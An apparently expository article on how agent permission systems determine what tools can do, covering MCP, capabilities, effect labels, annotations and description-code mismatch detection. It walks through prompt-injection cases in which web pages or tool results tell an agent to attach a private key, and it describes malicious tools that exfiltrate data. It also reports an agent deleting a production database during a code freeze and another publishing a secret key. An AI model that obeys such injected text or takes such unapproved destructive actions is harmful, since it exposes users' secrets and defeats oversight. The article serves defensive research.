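# Working Out What an AI Agent's Tool Can Do: Declarations, System-Call Traces, Mock Runs and Source Analysis

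## Agents, tools and the question of what a tool can do

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps and acts on the world outside the model. It may read a company's files, search the web, send e-mail or change a database. The language model only produces output such as text, so the agent does these things through tools, which are programs that it can call by name with arguments and whose results go back to the model. Strangers write many of the tools in common use, and a person who installs one often lets it run on their computer with all of their own permissions.

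A permission system is the part of an agent that allows, refuses or restricts tool calls. It needs information about what each tool can do to make these decisions sensibly. The supplier's description is the easiest evidence to consult, but nothing guarantees that it is complete or true. The other three sources of evidence are the requests a tool makes to the operating system while it runs, its behaviour on chosen inputs in a controlled environment, and its source code.

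### How a tool call works

A tool reaches the model as a piece of text. The text contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an argument schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts and their types. Take a small note-taking tool called save_note. This is everything the model receives about it:

```json
{
  "name": "save_note",
  "description": "Saves a note to the notes folder",
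  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "text": { "type": "string" },
      "attachment": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["text"]
  }
}
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to write down a dentist's appointment. The agent's program sends the model the user's request and the definitions of all the available tools. The model then outputs a structured request that names save_note and supplies a value for "text". No file has changed yet because, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, the model only emits the request, and other code carries out the operation. *Function calling* describes the same sequence for OpenAI's models, where the application runs the code.

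Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, call the part that carries out the request an interpreter and stress that it is an ordinary, deterministic program. The interpreter contacts the tool, waits for the result, adds it to the model's input and runs the model again. The model may then request another call or give the user a final answer. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that documents source code by reading local files with one tool, fetching background from the web with a second and writing a README file with a third. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer or the agent stops early, for instance after a timeout or too many calls.

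In this loop, ordinary software sits between the model's request and the action, so there is a fixed point at which to check permissions. The model chooses a tool from its definition alone, without access to the code behind it. Adam and colleagues compare tool descriptions to software documentation, which can be outdated, vague or misleading.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to connect each agent to each tool in their own way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for these connections. The US National Security Agency calls it the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, and Anthropic reported fourfold growth for the year in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28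 to Claude* (2026). PulseMCP, a public directory, listed more than 6,000 MCP servers when Bühler and colleagues wrote their paper.

An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. It may be a small script on the user's own laptop. The application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor, is the host. For each server, the host creates a client, which handles the connection. The client mainly uses two messages. It sends "tools/list" to request the server's tool definitions, and "tools/call" to send a tool's name and arguments. The server then runs the tool and returns the result.

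The standard leaves decisions about trust to the people who build hosts. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user a call's inputs before sending it. A tool's definition may also include annotations, which are optional hints about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

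### What a program needs from the operating system

A tool running on a computer can affect the rest of that computer only through the operating system. A running program is a process. The operating system keeps each process's memory separate and records which user account the process belongs to. A process can start another, called its child, which normally belongs to the same account.

A file is a named store of data on disk. When a process opens a file, the operating system checks the process's account against the file's access rights. A network connection is a channel through which a process exchanges data with a program on another machine, also called a host (in MCP, "host" means the user's application instead). An environment variable is a named piece of text that a process receives when it starts, usually copied from its parent process. Developers often keep secrets in environment variables,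 such as the keys that identify them to online services.

A process cannot open a file or a connection by itself. It has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. System calls are quite low-level. Adam and colleagues point out that programs use the same call, write, for files on disk, network connections and channels between processes, so the name of the call does not show where the data went. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program inside it can reach, for example to one folder and no network.

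### Local and remote servers

A remote MCP server runs on its supplier's machines and receives the client's requests over the web, while a local server runs on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the part of the standard for local servers, specifies that the client launches the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it over the server's standard input and output, the text channels a process has by default. A local server typically serves one client and a remote server many, according to the project's Model Context Protocol overview.

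A local server usually has all the user's rights because the client launches it under the user's account. Desktop operating systems give most rights to user accounts and few to individual programs, so when the server tries to open a file, the kernel applies the rules for that user. A note-taking tool can therefore open the user's tax records, or the private key the user needs to log in to other computers. It can also connect to any internet address the user could reach. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives an example of a malicious startup command that sends the user's private key to an outside address. The attack does not need to break any protection, because the user's account is allowed to read the key and open connections.

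Bühler and colleagues contrast MCP with Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs and the system enforces them while the app runs. MCP defines messages and roles but has no equivalent enforcement. The project's guidance recommends that clients launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and warn users that servers otherwise run with the same privileges as the client. However, Bühler and colleagues report that in practice many servers run without isolation.

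MCP limits what a server learns through the protocol. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the information it needs. But if the host saves its transcripts to disk in the user's account, a local server without a sandbox can open them.

A remote server cannot open files on the user's machine. It has the arguments of each call and any credentials the user has given it, and nobody outside the supplier can inspect or test the code it runs. Credentials can give both local and remote servers a great deal of authority. The NSA describes the GitHub MCP server, which connects agents to a site where programmers store code. Users gave its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones.

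### What save_note does

The definition of save_note promises one thing. Here is a version of its code, in the programming language Python:

```python
import time, requests
from pathlib import Path
import notekit                       # (d) also contains run_shell()

NOTES = Path.home() / "notes"
STATS = "https://stats.example.com/count"

def save_note(text, attachment=None):
    note = NOTES / f"{time.time_ns()}.txt"
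    note.write_text(notekit.tidy(text))                    # (a)
    requests.post(STATS, json={"length": len(text)})       # (b)
    if attachment:                                         # (c)
        with note.open("a") as f:
            f.write(Path(attachment).read_text())
    return "Note saved"
```

The code (a) writes the note into the notes folder, as described. It then (b) sends the length of the note to a statistics host. If the call includes an attachment path, the code (c) reads the file at that path and appends its contents to the note. The path can point to any text file the user's account can read. The tool also (d) ships with a library, notekit, which it uses to tidy the text. The library contains a function for running shell commands, which can start any program on the machine, but nothing in save_note calls this function.

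This can happen even when a tool's author is honest. Developers routinely collect usage statistics, and general-purpose libraries contain many functions that a given program never uses. Adam and colleagues' main example closely resembles save_note. The tool writes a file and also sends its own name and the file's size to a metrics service. They note that such logging may be acceptable for an open-source project but a leak for a company's private code. Some authors, however, do mean harm. Bühler and colleagues reproduce an example attack from GitHub in which a server presents itself as a Google Maps tool, and one of its functions replaces Google's address with an attacker's.

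A permission system has to decide what save_note may do before (b), (c) and (d) are known. The description covers only (a), although an argument name in the schema hints at (c). The record of a run with a short note and no attachment would show (a) and (b). A test triggers (c) only if it supplies an attachment path, and finding (d) requires examining the code, including the library's. Each form of evidence therefore reveals a different part of the list, and a permission system that relies on only one will miss some of these actions.

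A partial account of what a tool does can lead the system to allow too little or too much. If the system relies only on the description, allowing writes to the notes folder and blocking everything else, the connection in (b) fails and the code stops with an error. The user is left with a saved note without the attachment they asked for. If the system instead grants everything save_note could conceivably use, a note-taking tool gets access to the network and every readable file, and can run commands.

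Asking the user for confirmation does not solve this problem. A confirmation box for the dentist's appointment would show only the contents of the call, which are the name save_note and the text of the note, so the user would not see the statistics host. Adam and colleagues add that people tire of seeing many such prompts, and that asking assumes users understand the consequences of what they approve.

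*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines three terms that help describe what has gone wrong. Authority is the range of resources that a person or program may access and of effects it may produce. A permission is one operation or access that a policy allows. A grant is the part of the user's authority handed over for a task, under stated conditions. The user who asked for a note granted very little, but the process that runs save_note holds the user's whole authority. Narrowing that authority to the grant requires finding out which permissions the tool needs.

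### Hostile text and bad choices

Agents can also do damage through tools that hide nothing, for example when outside text misleads the model. A web page that the agent reads might contain an instruction to save a note with the user's private key as the attachment, and a model that follows it would call save_note with that path. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The tool does exactly what its arguments specify, and the fault lies in how the model handled the page. Zhou and Zhang write that information an agent picks up during a task may influence its decisions but cannot grant authority. Better knowledge of the tool does not stop the model from following the instruction, but it does reveal that the attachment argument can reach any readable file, which gives the permission system a reason to limit that argument.

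In the other case, there is no attacker, and the model makes a bad choice with a tool that works as described. Bühler and colleagues cite the Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when developers are supposed to leave the system alone. The agent had access to the database and had been confused by empty inputs. Adam and colleagues saw a less conspicuous failure with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asked the agent to copy a configuration file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contained a secret key, which the agent published with the rest of the project. The file tool copied a file and the Git tool uploaded a folder, as one would expect from an accurate description of each.

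## Capabilities and effects: two ways to state what a tool may do

Limits on save_note are commonly written in terms of capabilities or effects. A capability is something a tool is able or permitted to do to a kind of resource, such as reading files or opening network connections. An effect is what a particular call does outside the tool's own computation. If the user's note is "Dentist Tuesday 10:00", the call has two effects: it creates one file in the notes folder and sends the text's length, 21, to stats.example.com. The corresponding capabilities are writing files and using the network.

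### Capabilities in the strict and the loose sense

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the right to use it. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, credit Dennis and Van Horn with joining the name of a thing to the authority over it in 1966. In such a system, the operating system keeps a list for each computation. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as reading but not changing it. The program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it cannot refer to anything outside the list.

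Desktop operating systems mostly let any process name any path instead, and only the user's access rights limit what it opens. Bouras and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning that naming a resource is enough to act on it. In save_note, the model supplies the attachment path and the user's account supplies the right to read the file. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. With strict capabilities, the agent's program would open the attachment itself and give save_note a reference to that one file. A caller without a reference to the private key could not pass one to save_note.

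Writers on agent tools usually use "capability" more loosely, to mean an entry in a list, such as "network access", that some other program has to enforce. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests entries for reading and writing files, running shell commands, using the network, sending messages, using credentials and calling other tools. It describes an existing agent system, IronClaw, that has only four such permissions. Such an entry covers a whole kind of resource, and the tool never holds it as a reference.

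### Effects in programming languages and in tool calls

The term "effect" comes from programming language research. Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, proposed that every expression in a program should have both a type and an effect. The type describes the value the expression returns. The effect describes the side effects it may have and the regions, or parts of the program's state, they may involve. An expression that adds two numbers has a type but no effect. If it also stores the sum in a running total, it has a write effect on the region that holds the total.

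Lucassen wanted compilers to identify which parts of a program could safely run at the same time. That requires knowing the effects of every procedure a piece of code might call. But when programs pass procedures around as values, nobody can always work out in advance which procedure calls which. Lucassen therefore asked programmers to state the effects at certain points and had the compiler check them. Lucassen and David Gifford, who supervised Lucassen's thesis, published a paper on types, effects and regions in 1988.

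In this tradition an effect is a statement about code. *Type-and-Effect Systems* (Grossman, 2012) describes effects as "things that may happen" while a program runs. Work on agents more often uses the word for the event. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task effect as a change outside the agent that a tool call causes and that is observable, persistent or of practical consequence. It helps to distinguish an effect type, such as "write", from an effect, such as the creation of one particular file. An analyst can assign effect types before anyone calls the tool, but the effects depend on the call.

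A tool definition contains only the type from Lucassen's pair of type and effect. The schema gives the types of the inputs, but no compiler checks the description of the effects against the code.

### CapScope's definition

Bouras and colleagues combine the two units in CapScope, a system that checks the tool calls of coding agents. A capability in CapScope, written Cap[e, φ], pairs an effect type e with a predicate φ, a function that returns true or false for the arguments of a call. The capability covers a call if the tool has effect type e and φ is true of the arguments. CapScope runs a call if some capability covers it and blocks it otherwise.

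CapScope has the effect types Read, Write and Exec. Predicates for Read and Write resolve any ".." and symbolic links in a path, then test whether the path lies within a permitted folder. Predicates for Exec split a compound command and test every part, so permission to run the test program pytest does not allow a command that runs pytest and then something else.

Applied to save_note, the definition might give this capability:

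```text
e = Write
φ(text, attachment) = attachment is missing, or lies within ~/notes
```

It covers the dentist's appointment and blocks a call with the private key as attachment. However, it has no bearing on the connection to stats.example.com. The host appears in the code and in none of the arguments, so no predicate on the arguments can allow or forbid it. The same is true of the notes folder, which the code also chooses for itself. To limit these, the permission has to refer to the operations that the running process requests from the kernel, and it needs an effect type for the network, which CapScope lacks:

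```text
Cap[Write, path lies within ~/notes]
Cap[Read,  path lies within ~/notes]
Cap[Net,   host is stats.example.com]
```

The real list would be longer, since Python reads its own library files when it starts. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that a call and the operations it performs can differ. Permission to run pytest also lets the project's own code run, because pytest loads it, and they rely on a sandbox to control that code.

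### EffectWorld's labels

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) describe the whole tool with one label instead of a set of predicates. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop for training and testing small language models, where every tool has one of four effect labels. Each label implies a rule for the agent.

| Label | What a call does | Example | Rule for the agent |
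|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Computes a result from its arguments | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip the call if the value is already known |
| READ | Looks at the state without changing it | List e-mails | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| WRITE | Changes the state in a way that is correctable | Move a calendar event | Read the current state first |
| DESTRUCTIVE | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an e-mail | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

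Whether a tool is classed as WRITE or DESTRUCTIVE depends on the consequence of calling it. Sending an e-mail only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. A separate flag records whether a tool is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. Each tool also has a footprint, a pattern for the resources it reads and writes. The footprint of `update_event` is `event:{event_id}`, where the call's argument replaces `{event_id}`.

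These labels let a program judge an agent's conduct by replaying its calls, without a human or another model. Kovalenko and Redchych counted 94 destructive calls that an untrained small model made without confirmation in 498 tasks. The labels are reliable because the people who wrote them also wrote the simulated tools. A label on a tool from an unknown developer would be an unverified claim.

From its description, save_note is a WRITE tool, since the user can edit or delete a note. It is not idempotent, because the code names each file after the current time, so a repeated call leaves two notes. Its footprint includes file:{attachment}. The tool also sends a message to the statistics host, and nobody can take back what another company has received. A strict reader would therefore call the tool DESTRUCTIVE, and the agent would then have to ask for confirmation before every note. A single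 label has to cover both the file and the message, even though they carry very different risks.

### Four hard cases

A tool that fetches web pages would normally get the label READ because its requests change nothing on the server, but the address it requests can contain private data, such as a search term copied from the user's medical file. Liao and colleagues separate query tools, which read external state, from effect tools, which send information or change something, but a web fetch does both. It is safer to count sending any bytes to another host as an effect, whatever the server does with them. A rule restricting which hosts a tool may contact then limits who receives data, but private data can still go to a permitted host. CapScope has the same limit with files, since a permitted read followed by a permitted write can move a secret, and Bouras and colleagues say that it does not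 protect confidentiality.

A deletion that the user can undo is also hard to label, because the label depends on the environment as well as the tool. Deleting a calendar event looks like a WRITE if the calendar has a recycle bin, and is DESTRUCTIVE if it doesn't. The label can also depend on the arguments, as when one air fare is refundable and another is not. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that a single scale from reversible to irreversible cannot describe such operations. Deletion is idempotent, but its order relative to other operations matters, whereas adding one to a counter is not idempotent and its order doesn't matter. They also describe a company that withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it, which cancels the offer but doesn't undo the supplier's action. An undone deletion is therefore better recorded as two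 effects, the deletion and the restoration, along with whatever other people and programs did in between.

A tool can also write a file that another program executes later, such as one the system runs automatically when the user opens a terminal. A tool with only the capability to write files can put a command in such a file. The call's only effect is the write, but the command later runs with the user's full authority. Permission to write to a place from which other programs run code therefore amounts to permission to run code. The path matters more than the effect type here, because a write to a text file in the notes folder is normally harmless, while a write to a startup file should count as Exec.

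The last case is text that a tool returns to the model. Suppose save_note returned "Note saved" followed by an instruction to save another note with the private key attached. In Lucassen's scheme, returned text belongs to the type and not the effect, and the definition that Liao and colleagues use covers only changes outside the agent, so even a tool labelled PURE could return such text. Yet the text may determine the agent's next call. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) handle this in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* by recording how far to trust each tool's output. A list of capabilities needs a similar entry for every tool, because returning text requires no special permission.

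### What a tool can do and what the evidence shows

A profile lists the capabilities and effects attributed to a tool, with the evidence for each. Four sets make its accuracy easier to discuss. B is everything the tool can do, over all inputs, environments and times. O is what someone has observed it doing, S is what an analysis of its source code reports, and D is what its supplier declares.

For save_note, the effects at issue are (a) writing the note, (b) sending its length to the statistics host, (c) reading the attachment and (d) running shell commands through the library. Suppose the only test used a short note without an attachment, and the source analysis treated every library function as one the tool might use.

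| Set | Contents for save_note |
|---|---|
| D, declared | (a) |
| O, observed | (a), (b) |
| B, possible | (a), (b), (c) |
| S, reported by source analysis | (a), (b), (c), (d) |

O lies inside B because whatever has happened was possible. O is an under-approximation, so it may miss real behaviour. If the analysis is sound, meaning that it leaves out nothing the program can do, S contains B, which gives O ⊆ B ⊆ S. S is then an over-approximation, which may include behaviour that never happens. Ernst explains in *Static and dynamic analysis* that an analysis of source code must track many possible states of the program at once. It merges states to keep the work manageable, and Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2015) note in *In Defense of Soundiness* that the result then includes behaviours that occur in no execution. D has no fixed place in this chain because a supplier can write anything.

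The differences between the sets are useful because B is unknown. O − D, what someone observed but the supplier did not declare, contains (b). This is firm evidence that the description is incomplete, but we can't tell from it whether the omission was careless or deliberate. S − O contains (c) and (d), which the analysis reported but the test did not trigger. Only (c) is real, but the two look alike from outside. A further test with an attachment would move (c) into O. No number of tests would show that (d) is impossible, so ruling it out takes a more precise analysis that follows which functions the tool actually calls.

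D − S is empty here, but it would contain sending e-mail if the description also offered to e-mail the user a copy of each note. When S is sound, the tool cannot produce any effect in D − S. The description may list such an effect because it is out of date. The permission system should not grant permission for it, since a later version of the tool could use that permission. When S may be unsound, an effect in D − S is a warning that the analysis may have missed some code.

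The chain O ⊆ B ⊆ S holds only under certain conditions:

- The test, the analysis and later use all concern the same version of the tool and its libraries.
- The test recorder attributes to the tool only what the tool did, and the test environment is one that could occur in real use. A stand-in service that gives impossible replies may provoke impossible behaviour.
- The analysis covers all code that can run, including libraries, programs the tool starts and code it downloads while running.
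- All the sets use the same vocabulary.

The vocabulary condition is easy to break. The test of save_note showed a connection to stats.example.com. If the profile records this as "can connect to any host", O includes connections that nobody observed and may no longer lie inside B. "Uses the network" would be true, but the permission system could not use it to decide which hosts to allow.

### Coarse and fine vocabularies

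A coarse vocabulary has a few broad entries, such as "files" and "network". One observed connection establishes that a tool uses the network, and people can read the result. Tate and Leijen (2010) chose broad effects such as "pure" and "io" for a programming language to make code convenient to read and write. *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects* cites verbosity as the reason only one effect system, Java's for exceptions, has reached a widely used industrial language. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that fine-grained permissions remain uncommon in agents and warns that users tend to grant too much.

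However, a coarse rule treats different calls the same way. Denying save_note the network breaks it, while allowing the network lets a compromised library send the note anywhere. Fan and colleagues prove a version of this for rules that make one decision per call. For example, a user might ask an agent with an e-mail tool to summarise a web page and send the summary to the user's manager. In the harmless call, the page determines the body and the user determines the recipient, while in an attack the page determines both. A rule that blocks calls containing untrusted data also blocks the harmless call, and a rule that tolerates such data also allows the attack.

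A rule for each argument can distinguish the calls. PACT, a system by Fan and colleagues, assigns each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and tracks where each value came from. Web text may be used as content but not as a target. In controlled scenarios with perfect information about the origin of values, every version of PACT blocked all attacks. The version that treated the whole call as one unit completed 8.3% of harmless tasks, the version with one threshold for all the arguments of a capability completed 58.3%, and the version with separate rules for each role completed 100%.

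Fine rules need information that is harder to get. An argument named "query", for example, may be harmless text in one tool and a database command in another. When PACT had to work out roles and origins automatically for 20 real MCP tools, it got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins right. On the benchmark AgentDojo, PACT still blocked every attack on the three strongest models, but the models completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% without any defence and about 30% under CaMeL, which judges whole calls. These results support finer rules, although the controlled result overstates what they achieve in use.

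Bouras and colleagues found a similar pattern in 300 trials on five small Python repairs, with hostile instructions planted in the project. The planted action took effect in 47 of 75 runs without restrictions, in 33 of 75 under one policy written for the whole task, and in 3 of 75 under CapScope, which gave each sub-agent only the capabilities for its own step. Both restricted systems completed 68 repairs, against 72 without restrictions. In two of CapScope's failed runs, the initial grant had left out a write permission that the repair needed. CapScope's average run also took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because the model kept retrying blocked calls.

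A permission can also last too long. The system in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes each request by its tool, privilege, resource, kind of side effect, purpose and task phase, and withdraws temporary permissions when their subtask ends. In a controlled test, it rejected all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, while a comparison system with the same grants but no withdrawal allowed all ten.

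A profile written in advance cannot contain exact values for arguments that exist only when the model makes a call. Sometimes the user does not know them either. Liao and colleagues give the example of a request to send a report to a project's owner, whose address the agent has to look up. A footprint of the kind Kovalenko and Redchych use can hold a placeholder for such values. It records that save_note reads file:{attachment}, which means "any file" until a call supplies the path. Someone deciding whether to install the tool therefore has to judge it as able to read any file, but the permission system can restrict each call to the one path supplied.

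Coarse permissions are easier to justify for employees than for agents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations settled for broad job roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute a new set of permissions each time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this can go wrong, because a task description may be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. It therefore recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks stopped.

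## What a tool says about itself

The declared set D for save_note contained one effect because it came from one sentence, "Saves a note to the notes folder". Suppliers also describe their tools in several other places. A tool's declared intent is everything its supplier states about what it does. Some forms of declaration can express an effect more precisely than others, and a program can check only some of them.

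### Where suppliers describe their tools

According to Model Context Protocol, an MCP tool definition may contain a title and icons for display, an output schema and annotations, besides the name, description and input schema. A program can check only the schemas. A client can confirm that a call supplies "text" and that a result has the right form, but neither schema describes the tool's effects. In save_note's schema, for example, only the name of the "attachment" argument suggests that the tool will open a file.

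Documentation, such as the README file in a tool's code repository, can include details like the collection of usage statistics. A person may read it before installing the tool, but the model normally does not.

A manifest is a machine-readable list of the capabilities a tool asks for. One for save_note might look like this:

```json
{
  "files":   { "read": ["~/notes"], "write": ["~/notes"] },
  "network": ["stats.example.com"]
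}
```

A permission system can use a list of folders and hosts more easily than a prose description, because it can compare the list with the tool's actual requests. MCP's tool definition has no field for such a list. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills (add-ons for Amazon's voice assistant) all had an agreed vocabulary for permissions. In each case, researchers found that developers asked for more permissions than they needed. Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a kind of task, have no such vocabulary. Four proposals to change their standard would add fields such as credentials and required permissions.

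### MCP's four annotations

Annotations, added in March 2025, are the closest thing in MCP to a structured statement of a tool's effects. There are four besides a display title, and each is true or false. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* gives the value a client should assume for each one that is missing.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change its environment | false |
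| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an unpredictable or changing set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume that the tool may destroy data, that repeating a call may not be safe and that the tool reaches outside its own environment. Adding annotations can therefore only make a tool look safer.

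The vocabulary is also coarse. The developer of save_note could honestly set the first three hints to false, because each call changes the environment by adding a new file. The correct value of the fourth is unclear, since one fixed statistics host is arguably a closed set. None of the four shows that the tool can read any text file the user can, or that it reports the length of each note to another company. On a literal reading, destructiveHint would also be false for an e-mail tool, which Kovalenko and Redchych label DESTRUCTIVE.

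Many suppliers leave the annotations out. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Of the servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so looking only at well-known servers understates how often annotations are missing.

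The applications that receive the hints mostly ignore them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts and developer kits in *When Neither Side Confirms*. In 39 of them, a destructive hint did not affect whether the user had to approve a call.

### What hints can and cannot do

Under MCP, clients should distrust annotations from untrusted servers because a false one can make a client skip a safeguard. For example, if a client skips confirmation for read-only tools, an attacker can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files, and the client will run it without asking.

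In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol described how its designers had disagreed about whether tool annotations are worth having if clients can't trust them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how they could act on it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

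The maintainers do see uses for hints. A client can use hints from a trusted server to decide when to ask for confirmation, so that it reads a file at once but opens a dialog before deleting one. A company can rely more on annotations from its own servers than on those from a server that an employee found online. Titles are useful whatever their source, since the worst outcome is a bad display name. A policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call, can combine hints with other signals. It might, for example, block open-world tools after a session has accessed private data. In practice, however, most clients treat any installed server as trusted and make no further distinction.

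Hints do not help a model resist an instruction planted in a web page, prevent a server from deliberately misdescribing its tools, or restrict what a tool does when it runs. They also describe one tool at a time, while much of the danger comes from combinations. The maintainers cite the software developer Simon Willison, who warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent. Searching a mailbox may be harmless in one session but the first step of a data theft in another, depending on the other tools available.

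The maintainers therefore suggest asking whether a proposed annotation is a hint, which is still useful if some servers get it wrong, or a contract, which is useful only when it is true. The guarantee for a contract should come from a part of the system that can enforce it.

Five proposals for new or related annotations were open in March, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. An interest group that the Model Context Protocol project chartered in April is reviewing such proposals, but its recommendations are not binding. One of its open questions is whether tool results, as well as tool definitions, should have annotations, which would help a client judge how far to trust returned text.

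### Descriptions that do not match the code

With so few annotations in use, a model learns most of what it knows about a tool from the description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define what it means for the description to be wrong. They treat the name, schema and description text together as the description. Φ stands for functionality, the task the tool performs, and Ψ for its effects on the environment. A tool is inconsistent if

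```text
Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act    or    Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim
```

Either the tool's claimed and actual functionality differ, or the tool has an effect that its description does not disclose. An undisclosed effect belongs to B − D.

By this standard, a tool is inconsistent if it does less than its description offers, but not if the description discloses an effect that never happens. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) is stricter. It describes declared and actual behaviour using one list of 29 capabilities and counts any capability that appears on only one side as a deviation. If a platform grants whatever a skill declares, a declared capability that the code never uses is an unnecessary permission.

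Shi and colleagues divide inconsistency into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with a file-search tool.

| Kind | Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Undeclared | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Functionality | Overclaimed | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Functionality | Misclaimed | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
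| Functionality | Ambiguous | Process local files | Searches files by name |
| Side effect | Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| Side effect | State mutation | Search local files by name | First gives every account full access to the folder |
| Side effect | Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term to a remote server |

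Under the general definition, save_note is inconsistent because it sends the note's length to a host that its description doesn't mention. It fits the data leakage subtype only if a note's length counts as sensitive. The attachment feature is harder to classify because Shi and colleagues treat the schema as part of the description, and the schema names the argument without explaining it.

One of the real tools they found is described as offering weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates. Another, for a financial exchange, is described as asking for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order, but its code submits it directly. *SkillConsist* (2026), a later study of agent skills, puts such cases in a separate category, conflict, in which the code contradicts something the documentation requires. A third tool, which supposedly just echoes a message, adds a secret key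 from the environment to the text it returns.

Some descriptions are ambiguous. One tool's description reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but its code uploads the PDF to an outside service. Shi and colleagues read this as claiming that the conversion happens locally, though "local" may describe only the file. The undisclosed upload is a problem on either reading.

### How DCIChecker finds mismatches

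Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker to look for such cases automatically. It works from source code and never runs the tool.

DCIChecker first finds each tool and the code behind it, recognising four of the ways Python developers register MCP tools. It takes the description from the registration or, if there is none, from the comment at the top of the function, because MCP's Python developer kit does the same. It then collects the functions in the same project that the tool's main function calls, and the functions those call, down to three levels, leaving out common library code such as arithmetic and logging. It also lists calls that often have effects, such as network requests and file deletions, together with any fixed arguments. For save_note, the list would include the requests.post call that contacts the statistics host.

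A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares this bundle of code with the description. It judges whether the two are consistent in response to a direct prompt, and whether they are inconsistent in response to a reverse prompt. Each answer includes a reason and, if the model finds a problem, a subtype. If the two answers agree, including on the subtype, DCIChecker accepts the result. Otherwise the model receives both sets of reasons in a third prompt and arbitrates.

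The two opposite questions are needed because models tend to favour the answer that a question's wording suggests. Shi and colleagues checked by hand 400 real pairs of description and code, half of which DCIChecker had flagged. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are truly inconsistent, and recall is the share of truly inconsistent pairs that the checker flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
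|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Reverse prompt only | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

Used alone, the direct prompt missed more than half of the mismatches, and the reverse prompt raised many false alarms. Their results differed on 153 of the 400 pairs. On 280 synthetic mismatches, DCIChecker caught 26 of the 40 ambiguity examples and at least 38 of the 40 examples of every other subtype.

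The checker's recall over the whole collection is probably lower than the reported 97.46%. Flagged pairs made up half of the hand-checked sample but only about a ninth of all the pairs with a description. The checker wrongly passed 5 of the 200 unflagged pairs in the sample. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the roughly 15,100 pairs it passed in the whole collection, which puts recall nearer 83%. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the published count of mismatches is too low.

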